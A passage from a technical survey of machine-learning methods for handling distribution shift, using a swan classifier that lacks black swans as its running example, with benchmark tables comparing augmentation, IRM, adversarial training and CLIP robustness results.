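
| Colour changes during pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong changes, some copies in greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
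| Strong changes, no greyscale | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Realistic changes of lighting | 47.3% | 42.8% |

The strongest changes were best by almost 13 points for general objects and worst by almost 13 points for flowers. The realistic changes imitate light sources between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, roughly from a warm lamp to a blue sky. They make a white swan look yellowish or bluish, so using them requires much weaker assumptions than using the strong changes, but they wouldn't help with black swans.

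Zini and colleagues say a network should ignore colour for cars and chairs, but not for birds. That is sensible for telling a goldfinch from a bullfinch, but "swan" covers species of different colours, so whether to ignore colour depends on how the labels divide up the birds. If some labels depend on colour and others don't, a developer could follow Zini and colleagues and join the features of two networks, one pretrained with strong colour changes and one with realistic ones. This improved results by more than 5% on several tasks.

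#### Changing the texture

Other augmentations target texture. One of them repaints photographs in the style of various artworks, which leaves the shapes but scrambles the surfaces. It assumes that shape decides the label. Santurkar and colleagues tried it on their unseen subtypes with a ResNet-18, along with two simpler alterations. These are the results for LIVING-17:

| Training images | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes |
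|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0% | 58.2% |
| Random blocks erased | 93.1% | 59.6% |
| Random noise added | 80.1% | 46.2% |
| Repainted in artistic styles | 79.2% | 44.0% |

Erasing blocks made no clear difference, given margins of error of more than two points. The artistic styles cost about 14 points on unseen subtypes. The researchers suspect that texture is useful for these tasks, which seems right, since a polar bear's fur is still fur. An assumption that would help with black swans can therefore hurt elsewhere. (They did not tune the settings much, so the noise result in particular might improve.)

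### Looking for rules that hold in every source

Augmentation requires the developer to name the misleading attribute. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a form of the invariant learning that ProME builds on, is meant to find the attribute by comparing photographs from several sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows photographed in two countries, with 80% of them on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Because the link between cows and grass varies, a classifier should not rely on it. A developer who shuffles the two sets together loses the information that the link varies.

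IRM splits a classifier into a representation $\Phi$ and a last layer $w$. If $R^e$ is the average loss on source $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Under this constraint, the same last layer must be the best possible one for each source separately. If the representation contains "standing on grass", the best weight on it differs between the two countries, so no single last layer satisfies the constraint. In place of the missing data, the method relies on the assumption that true signs of a cow are related to the label in the same way everywhere, and that misleading ones aren't.

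The constraint is hard to enforce, because it contains an optimization problem for each source. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Bigl(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2\Bigr)$$

$\Phi$ is the whole classifier, and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If moving $w$ slightly away from 1 would lower the loss on some source, the classifier is too confident or not confident enough on that source, and the objective adds a penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives the penalty more weight.

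#### Coloured digits

The best-known test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, each labelled by whether it is below five. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that read every digit perfectly would get only 75% right. They then coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training source and 90% in the other. In the test images, colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

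Colour is a better guide than the digit's shape in training, with an average match rate of 85%. But colour's match rate is 80% in one source (odds of 4 to 1) and 90% in the other (odds of 9 to 1), so no single level of confidence in colour is right for both. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in each. The penalty for relying on colour is small, however, so with the loss and penalty above, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 20 before a rule based only on the digit beats the best rule based only on colour.

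| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the reliance on colour, even though nobody had identified colour as the problem beforehand. The greyscale network did even better, but its designer had to know to remove colour.

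Both sources included some digits with the unusual colour, though. These made up between 10% and 20% of the training digits, so the unusual kind was rare rather than missing, and it was much more common than the ten black swans in the invented collection.

IRM can't work if no source contains black swans or white birds of other kinds. Every white bird is then a swan and every dark bird is not, so classifying by colour works equally well in every source and passes the test for invariance. Adding white geese and egrets in different proportions across the sources would make "white means swan" unreliable. But as long as every dark bird is a coot or a cormorant, "dark means not a swan" still holds in every source, and this is the half of the rule that misclassifies black swans.

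A test in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) comes close to this situation. It used another set of coloured digits, with two labels and two colours per label, and split the images into four sources in which each label had one fixed colour. IRM did no better than standard training, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. IRM's result would be expected if the two labels shared no colours, because colour would then identify the label in every source. IRM also did no better than standard training with two sources that contained the same colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60.

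#### Too few sources

In the coloured digits, colour is the only property whose link with the label changes. Photographs of birds can differ in background, lighting and season, and some combination of these may, by chance, appear to have a stable link with the label. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when this occurs in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and every property follows a bell curve whose centre changes sign with the label. The centre for a stable property is the same in every source, while the centres of the $d_e$ varying properties differ. If the network only sees linear mixtures of the properties and has unlimited data from $E$ sources, the best solution under IRM ignores all the varying properties if and only if

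$$E>d_e$$

leaving aside some special coincidences. With fewer sources, there is always a solution that uses varying properties, satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the correct one.

An example with two sources and two varying properties shows why. Suppose the score for white plumage among swans averages 1 in the first source and 2 in the second, while the score for a watery background averages 2 in the first and 1 in the second. For other birds the signs are reversed, and every score has a spread of 1. Each property varies between the sources, but their sum averages 3 for swans in both, with the same spread. The best weight on the sum is the same in both sources, so IRM keeps the sum. Both scores then wrongly count against a black swan on a lawn. A third source in which both scores average 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would average 2 there.

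In general, each source adds one equation and each varying property adds one unknown. When there are at least as many unknowns as equations, some mixture of varying properties satisfies all the equations. The coloured digits had two sources and one varying property, which is consistent with IRM's success there, although the networks were not linear. Datasets of real photographs are likely to have far more varying properties than sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a classifier using only varying properties can beat the correct one on the training sources, if those properties are informative enough.

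More sources may not be enough for non-linear networks. The proof for this case constructs a classifier that ignores the varying properties on photographs resembling the training sources and behaves like standard training on all others. With 100 varying properties, this classifier can differ from one that always ignores them on fewer than 4 training images in a million, so the difference barely affects the penalty. On a sufficiently different source, such as a lake with only black swans, it makes the same errors as a classifier from standard training. The researchers conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over standard training in this setting. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists and nearly minimizes the penalized objective, but it doesn't establish whether training would produce it.

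*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds experimental evidence against the penalty. On variations of the coloured digits, the practical version of IRM failed more visibly when colour was stable and the digit was misleading. Later comparisons of many methods also include IRM and its relatives.

### Putting "black" and "swan" together

A child who has seen white swans and black crows can imagine a black swan. A network might recognize a black swan without having seen one in training if it learned "black" from coots and "swan" from white swans, and if its features represented the two separately. Researchers call this compositional generalization. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested when networks can do it.

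Each image shows a single object with two labelled properties, such as a digit and its colour. Each property has $n$ possible values, so there are $n^2$ combinations. During training, each value appears with only $k$ values of the other property, and the test uses the remaining combinations. With three colours, three digits and $k=2$, the network is trained on six combinations and tested on the other three.

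The experimental conditions favored the networks. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with labels for both properties and picked the best version of each network by its score on the test images. A swan developer would have to label the plumage and would have no black swans to test each version on.

Even so, networks that were almost perfect on the six familiar combinations often failed on the rest. Recognition of coloured digits fell by about 78%. In every dataset, recognition of at least one property fell much less, by 3% to 17%, so the networks seem to have still recognised the easier property but misidentified the harder one.

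More images of the same combinations made little difference. With $n=3$ and $k=1$, every colour goes with exactly one shape, just as white goes with swans and dark with coots. Even with 30,000 training images instead of 7,500, accuracy on new combinations was 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This supports the argument from missing coverage that more photographs of white swans won't help.

Training on more combinations did help. When the network was trained on fewer than a tenth of them, it did no better than chance on the others. With between a quarter and three quarters, accuracy on new combinations was between 60% and 80%, and with more than three quarters it passed 90% on most of the datasets.

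#### Features that add up

Uselis and colleagues trace the improvement to the way the network stores the properties. In the best networks, the features of an image were close to a sum of one part for its shape and one for its colour:

$$u_{\text{shape, colour}}=u_{\text{shape}}+u_{\text{colour}}$$

If this holds exactly for birds, three groups determine the fourth:

$$u_{\text{black swan}}=u_{\text{white swan}}+u_{\text{coot}}-u_{\text{egret}}$$

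Subtracting an egret's features from a coot's leaves the change from white to black, assuming that the two birds count as the same shape. Adding that change to a white swan's features gives those of a black swan. The calculation needs white birds of other kinds, because white swans and coots differ in both shape and colour. A developer who can't find any black swans therefore still has a reason to collect images of white geese and egrets.

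Uselis and colleagues prove that a network can recognise every combination of two properties after seeing each value with only two values of the other property, provided that its features are exactly the sum of one part for each property and that these parts are sufficiently independent. With ten shapes and ten colours, training on 20 combinations would be enough to recognise the other 80. In their experiments, the network developed such features only after it had seen most of the combinations. When it had seen about a quarter, a new last layer fitted on all combinations could identify both properties perfectly, but the features were not yet sums of this kind, and the original last layer made mistakes on unseen combinations.

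Perfect features allow a network to learn the right rule but don't ensure that it will. The rule "white and swan-shaped" also classifies white swans, egrets and coots correctly, and if shape is sometimes unclear, it makes fewer mistakes in training than a rule based on shape alone. The plumage labels in these experiments don't remove that advantage.

Pretraining provides part of the structure. The researchers tested CLIP and DINOv2, two large pretrained models, by estimating each value's part from its combinations with just two partners. The better of the two models exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP was best at colour and DINOv2 at shape, but neither was reliable on all properties. Pretrained models beat networks trained from scratch, and they also improved when the last stage of training included more combinations. Large datasets aren't necessarily varied. In LAION-400M,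 a collection of 400 million captioned web images, most pairs of adjectives and nouns never occur.

### Training against tiny changes

Adversarial training aims at a different weakness. Someone who knows a network's parameters can often change its answer with an alteration too small to see. Modas defines such an alteration $\delta$ as the one that raises the loss most while its size stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training looks for the worst alteration of every training image and trains on the result:

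$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\bigl(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)$$

The inner maximum has the same form as the worst case in group DRO, but it ranges over nearby images instead of groups. It relies on images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other having the same label. This is almost always true, but it doesn't determine the labels of black swans, which are very far from the training images.

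A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of $\varepsilon=0.5$ allows an average change of about 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If a swan fills a tenth of the picture and turning it black lowers each of its values by 0.8, the size of the change is $0.8\times\sqrt{15{,}053}\approx 98$, about 200 times the limit.

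Adversarial training might even favour the colour rule. It discourages reliance on faint patterns that a small alteration can erase, and plumage colour is among the hardest features in the picture to erase. Modas finds that networks tend to ignore features that don't help distinguish the classes, and that adversarial training exploits this tendency. In a training set without black swans, colour distinguishes the classes extremely well.

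Santurkar and colleagues tried adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.5$ on their four tasks. Compared with standard training, it changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen subtypes by between $-2.3$ and $+0.8$ points, and none of the differences exceeded the margin of error. On LIVING-17, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.0%. After the last layer was refitted on the new subtypes, adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by one or two points on every task, but lowered a smaller ResNet-18's accuracy on every task. The method may produce slightly more reusable features in some networks.

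### Turning unfamiliar images away

When a photograph is unlike anything in the training set, a classifier could also pass it to a person instead of labelling it. This replaces the assumption about black swans with the weaker assumption that the program can detect such photographs.

The simplest signal that the network needs help is low confidence, such as a highest label probability below 80%. This signal would miss most black swans if the training set has dark coots, because Bayes' theorem then gives a dark bird zero probability of being a swan, and the network would assign its wrong label a probability of 100%.

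Another signal is the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. If swans and coots differ by 1 in shape and by 2 in colour, a black swan, with a swan's shape and a coot's colour, is 2 from the white swans but only 1 from the coots. A program that rejects anything more than 1.5 from the nearest group would accept it and label it a coot. A limit of 0.5 would reject it, but would also reject many ordinary birds in odd poses. If the training set has no dark birds, the nearest group is 2 away, so the black swan is easy to flag.

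However, the classifier should label the black swan as a swan, not just flag it as unfamiliar, while still rejecting a swan-shaped pedal boat. Both are unfamiliar, and distance alone can't show that the new colour is unimportant and the new material is decisive. Someone could shrink the colour differences in the features before measuring distances, but that relies on the same assumption as repainting the training birds, that plumage colour doesn't affect the label.

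Rejection is still useful when errors have serious consequences and a person is available to label the rejected images. A program that flagged all 500 black swans on the Australian lake would have labelled none of them, but it would have avoided 500 wrong answers. A person could then have labelled a few dozen of the flagged photographs and used them to refit the last layer, supplying the kind of example that was missing from training.

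## Comparisons of many methods on many datasets

Most of the scores in the last three sections come from papers that introduce a method, and such papers are weak evidence that the method works better than others. Researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully and to choose datasets where the problem it addresses is severe. Many also use group-labelled validation images to choose settings. Just Train Twice, for example, did much worse without them.

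Recent papers have some of the same weaknesses. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues compared ProME with scores that other researchers had published using their own protocols. ProME's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the next best method with the same access to group labels. But its lead over DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA was at most one point, so the average might be quite different with other datasets.

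In a large comparison, one team trains all the methods under the same conditions. The three comparisons below date from 2020 to 2023. Their networks are now old, but the problems they exposed in testing remain.

### The same methods under other conditions

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. Nine contain images, including three sets of chest X-rays, and three contain text. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds.

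They ran the comparison with group labels for all images, for the validation images only, and for none. Their main results are for the case without group labels, which they consider the hardest and most realistic. Without these labels, a method that needs groups has to use the classes instead. In the swan task, group DRO would balance swans against other birds and give a black swan no more weight than a white one.

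The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with figures from earlier papers. For the column with group labels, Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, to find the best score each method could reach.

| Method | Earlier paper | New comparison, all group labels | New comparison, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
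| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% | 86.9% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 91.0% | 89.0% |

The missing labels therefore account for only 5.5 points of group DRO's 18.3-point drop from 91.4% to 73.1%. The rest probably comes from regularization. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and group DRO's step size, but their list of settings includes neither the L2 penalty nor the adjustment for group size. Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% without either of these, which is close to the 78.6% that Yang and colleagues got with the labels.

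A broad comparison can therefore underrate a method that needs unusual settings. This may also have happened to Just Train Twice, which depends heavily on the length of its first training round and scored only 72.0% even with group labels.

DFR's score on Waterbirds dropped only a little without group labels because the validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so refitting the last layer on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds roughly balances the groups as well. On CelebA, DFR scored 86.3% with group labels for the validation images and 73.7% without them.

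### Rebalancing the features or the last layer

Yang and colleagues trained the representation and the last layer separately, each on either ordinary or balanced data, to find out which part of a network needs correcting. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training, averaged over the datasets in which each type of shift dominates.

| Type of shift | Balanced data for the representation | Balanced data for the last layer |
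|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Unseen attribute | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

The gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance support the idea behind DFR, that standard training often learns usable features but weights them badly. Under attribute imbalance, the last layer has no misleading weight on colour to correct, and the problem is that the network was trained on too few dark birds. Balanced data helped a little while the network was still learning its features, but not afterwards. Yang and colleagues conclude that features from standard training are good enough only for some types of shift, a narrower claim than Kirichenko and colleagues made from Waterbirds and CelebA.

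### Datasets with unseen attributes

Three of the datasets test networks on attributes or combinations missing from training. NICO++ has 60 classes of objects and animals in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed the rarest combinations of class and context from the training set, so a class might have no training images on grass although other classes do. The swan task would have the same gap if its training set had dark coots but no black swans. In ImageNetBG, the test images have backgrounds that are absent from the training set. In Living17, the training images of bears include no polar bears.

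| Method | NICO++ | ImageNetBG | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.0% ± 4.1 | 76.8% ± 0.9 | 27.7% ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 31.1% ± 0.9 | 76.4% ± 0.2 | 31.1% ± 1.0 |
| DFR | 38.0% ± 3.8 | 74.4% ± 1.8 | 26.3% ± 0.4 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies without group labels, except for Living17, where they are average accuracies. DFR's lead of three points on NICO++ is smaller than the error range of either score. No method here is clearly better than standard training on all three datasets.

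The NICO++ scores are especially noisy. Each score is the lowest accuracy on any of 360 combinations of class and context, and each combination has at most 50 test images. With 50 images, one mistake lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Some methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images, so their worst combination must have had fewer. That combination also may not have been one of those missing from training.

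In Living17 and ImageNetBG, all classes are the same size and there are no attribute labels, so a method that balances classes has nothing to change. Reweighting matched standard training to the last digit on both datasets.

The Living17 results also show roughly how much luck affects the scores. The classes are equal in size, so drawing equally from each is nearly the same as standard training, but the resampling method scored 31.4% and standard training 27.7%. The reported errors of about one point are too small to explain the gap, perhaps because Yang and colleagues repeated only the final training with new seeds, not the search for settings. The training recipe can matter even more. Santurkar and colleagues used standard training on their version of the task and got 58.2% on unseen subtypes, about twice the score of any method in this comparison.

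Pretraining mattered more on NICO++ than the choice of method. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for vision transformers after standard training, without group labels.

| Pretraining images | NICO++ | Waterbirds | CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 33.3% | 49.4% | 40.4% |
| Larger version of ImageNet, 14 million | 50.0% | 69.9% | 47.5% |
| Instagram photographs with hashtags, 3.6 billion | 50.0% | 82.7% | 52.5% |
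| Web images with captions (CLIP), 400 million | 33.3% | 26.5% | 42.2% |

The first three rows suggest that a larger and more varied collection helps, most of all for everyday photographs. CLIP's low scores show that size alone isn't enough, though its pretraining method differs too. The larger collections may also contain the combinations that are missing from the NICO++ training set. This would help a developer who needs a working swan classifier, but it makes the test less informative about learning from white swans alone.

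### Choosing a model without group labels

A network's worst-group accuracy can rise and fall during training, so researchers have to choose when to stop. Yang and colleagues tested several stopping criteria that need no group labels. For each training run, they compared the worst-group test accuracy at each criterion's stopping point with the run's highest worst-group test accuracy.

Stopping training at the highest average accuracy lost 15.0 points over six representative datasets, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy (the accuracy on the label the network handles worst) lost only 1.8. Over all 12 datasets, the losses were 10.2 and 2.4 points.

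The difference was greatest on CheXpert, at 30.9 points against 0.4. About 90% of its X-rays have the same label, so a network can have high average accuracy while misclassifying many of the others, which lowers its worst-class accuracy. On MetaShift, where the classes are about the same size, the two criteria worked almost equally well.

Worst-class accuracy would not expose the colour rule in the swan task. The rule gets 99% of the swans and 99% of the other birds right, so its worst-class accuracy is 99%. A classifier that ignored colour and recognised 90% of every group would score only 90%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would favour the colour rule.

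This seems to have happened with CXRMultisite, a set of X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital supplied 90% of the pneumonia patients, and the other supplied 90% of the healthy patients. Only about 2% of the images show pneumonia. Standard training produced networks that apparently always predicted "no pneumonia", with 98.3% average accuracy and 0% accuracy on the worst group.

Without group labels, group DRO and DFR both reached 90.4% accuracy averaged over the classes, but only about 50% averaged over the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Classifying by hospital alone would give 90% and 50%, so rebalancing the classes seems to have replaced one bad rule with this one. Accuracy on the worst group stayed below 1%.

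(The summary table in the paper lists 50.1% for standard training and 59.2% for group DRO on this dataset, although the detailed results give 0% for both. The figures for Living17 and MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes, don't match the detailed worst-group results either. Averages that include these datasets, possibly including the gain of 11.9 points under class imbalance, are therefore not purely about worst-group accuracy.)

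It is still safest to choose using a validation set with enough images of the rare group, as Delzer and Bender's trouble with skewed validation data also suggests.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure precision, which is how often a model is right when it assigns a given label. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any label.

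Suppose a test set has 20 swans and 1,980 other birds. A cautious classifier finds 10 of the swans and calls 10 other birds swans, so half of its "swan" answers are right. A second classifier correctly labels 90% of the swans and 90% of the other birds. It finds 18 swans but also calls 198 other birds swans, so only 8% of its "swan" answers are right. The second classifier would frustrate most people searching for swans, even though its worst-class accuracy is 90% and the first classifier's is 50%.

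The figures for CheXpert follow this pattern, while on Waterbirds everything improved.

| Measure | CheXpert, standard training | CheXpert, DFR | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.7% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| Average accuracy | 88.6% | 79.1% | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Worst-case precision | 42.3% | 28.6% | 60.7% | 78.3% |
| Calibration error | 5.0% | 25.6% | 12.9% | 6.9% |

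Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CheXpert the gap grew fivefold, which matters if doctors use the predicted probabilities to decide which X-rays to look at first.

The Waterbirds results show that the tradeoff between worst-group accuracy and precision isn't universal, though Yang and colleagues call it fundamental. I think it depends on what the method changes. A method that mainly makes the network more likely to give a rare label finds more true cases but also raises more false alarms, while one that stops the network from relying on the background can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. Anyone who reports worst-group accuracy should therefore also report precision, measured on a mix of images like the one the classifier will be used on.

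### Standard training against methods for new sources

Some training methods aim to make classifiers work on images from a new source, such as another hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight of these methods with standard training on seven image collections in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They ran the tests with their own software, DomainBed.

For each collection, they held out one source for testing and trained on the others, then repeated this with every source. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They ran the entire study three times, including the search for settings, so their error ranges include variation from luck in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

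The researchers chose settings in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-back images from the training sources;
- by leaving out each training source in turn and measuring accuracy on it;
- by accuracy on images from the test source, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

The table shows accuracy on the test source, averaged over all seven collections and for the coloured digits alone. CORAL and MMD train a network to produce features with similar statistics in every source.

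| Images used to choose settings | Standard training, all collections | Best other method, all collections | Standard training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training sources left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

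No method beat standard training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways the researchers chose the settings. Group DRO, with each source as a group, did slightly worse than standard training under all three.

On four of the collections, standard training also beat the best scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers. On PACS, for example, which mixes photographs with cartoons and other drawings, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and note that the other methods might benefit from the same improvements.

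On the coloured digits, where IRM had done well in its own paper, the results depended heavily on how the researchers chose settings. IRM beat standard training by almost 12 points when they chose settings using images from the test source, but its advantage disappeared when they used images from the training sources.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well many methods perform, because validation images from the training sources contain the same spurious correlation and so favour the wrong settings. This is a fair explanation of the low scores, but someone developing a swan classifier would have the same problem. Good settings for IRM may exist, but the developer can't find them using a collection in which white birds are nearly always swans. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it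 comes with a way to choose its settings.

They also have doubts about the datasets. They point out that there is little reason to expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons, and that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few. The same is true of black swans, if the developer knows they are missing from the training data.

### Shifts that occur in practice

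Datasets of cartoons and coloured digits are convenient for experiments, but their shifts may not resemble those that cause problems in practice. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore worked with specialists in fields such as ecology and medicine to assemble ten datasets with realistic shifts. Each training image is marked with its source, such as the camera or hospital, which a method can use to look for patterns that hold across all sources.

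One of the datasets, FMoW, has about 524,000 satellite images to be classified into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Africa has far fewer images than the Americas. The official score is the accuracy for the worst region. Accuracy on the test images was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. These two accuracies don't show how much of the gap is due to the shortage of African training images, since the African test images may also be harder to classify.

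Another dataset, iWildCam, contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, with 182 animal species as labels. Training and test photographs come from different cameras, which differ in lighting, vegetation and the animals that pass by. For each species, the F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of its photographs that the classifier identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. This avoids the problem with precision described above, although a species with very few photographs can make the score noisy.

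Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on shifted data than on data like their training data, both on iWildCam and on the other nine datasets. Existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the gap. Results were similar on a smaller set of wildlife-camera photographs in DomainBed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the training locations, standard training reached 47.2% accuracy on new locations, and the best of the other methods reached 49.3%.

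A method that works on one kind of shift may fail on another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method made networks more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. A good score on Waterbirds is therefore a reason to try a method on swans, but the method still needs to be tested on black swans.

WILDS is biased because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that clearly lowered performance. They also examined shifts that did not, such as a change of location when recognising objects in street scenes, and described them in an appendix. The ten datasets are useful for testing whether a method helps when a shift does harm, but not for estimating how often shifts do harm.

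## Tests of models trained on web-scale image collections

A developer with too few images of black swans can start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. A collection that large almost certainly contains many black swans. Most of the research on whether such models still fail on unusual images concerns CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. The main findings date from 2020 to 2024, but CLIP is still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard basis for recognising objects without a fixed list of classes.

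### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder $f_I$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder $f_T$ turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's list is similar to its own caption's list and different from the lists of other captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions.

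In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 if their lists point in the same direction. The loss on image $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\gamma}}$$

and a matching term compares each caption with all the images. The number $\gamma$ is also learned, and a small value makes slight differences in similarity count for more. The loss is low when CLIP can pick the right caption out of all $N$. If a caption mentions a black swan, both the colour and the kind of bird help with this, whereas the plain label "swan" gives a network no reason to keep track of colour except as a clue to the label.

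CLIP can classify photographs without any training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The developer writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a swan" and "a photo of a coot", and the text encoder turns each into a list $t_y$. The probability of label $y$ for photograph $x$ is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(f_I(x),\,t_y)/\gamma}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\cos(f_I(x),\,t_{y'})/\gamma}}$$

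Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.01 and a photograph of a white swan has a similarity of 0.28 with the swan caption and 0.26 with the coot caption. The probability of "swan" is then 88%. If black plumage lowers the similarity with the swan caption to 0.25 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability falls to 27%.

CLIP never trains on the developer's skewed photographs, so any bias comes from the web images and their captions. People probably mention a swan's colour more often when it is black, so an image of a black swan may match "a photo of a black swan" better than "a photo of a swan". The developer could write captions for both colours and count a match with either as "swan".

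### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

The usual way to measure CLIP's robustness comes from a study of older models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 with standard training, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data.

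Many of the 213 conditions used artificial changes such as noise, blur or simulated fog. Seven used only unmodified images. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a new test set collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's original test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles.

Accuracy on a shifted test set isn't enough to compare robustness, because a better classifier usually scores higher on every test set. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores 1 point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard test, compared with 5 for the first.

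They therefore fit a curve $\beta$ to the standard models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr)$$

A high $\rho$ doesn't by itself make a model useful. Suppose a typical model scores 75% on the original test and 63% on the shifted one, and someone replaces half its answers with random guesses among a thousand classes. The scores fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. If the curve is a straight line of slope 1 on a log-odds scale, it predicts a shifted score of about 25% for a model that scores 37.5% on the original test, so guessing has produced an effective robustness of about 6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that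 an intervention causes, which here is minus 31.5 points.

Accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Adversarially trained models gained 6.7 points of effective robustness in a test on neighbouring video frames, but their relative robustness there averaged −8.5 points.

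Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it helped only a little. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. It was 1.1 points for one model trained on 300 million images from Google but −0.2 for another trained on the same images, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation.

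ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings and other artistic versions of objects, was an exception because some training methods also helped. Models with extra training data gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, while a combination of two augmentation methods gained 11.2 points and an adversarially trained model gained 22.7. The adversarially trained model's accuracy on ImageNet-R also rose by 5.7 points.

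### What made CLIP more robust

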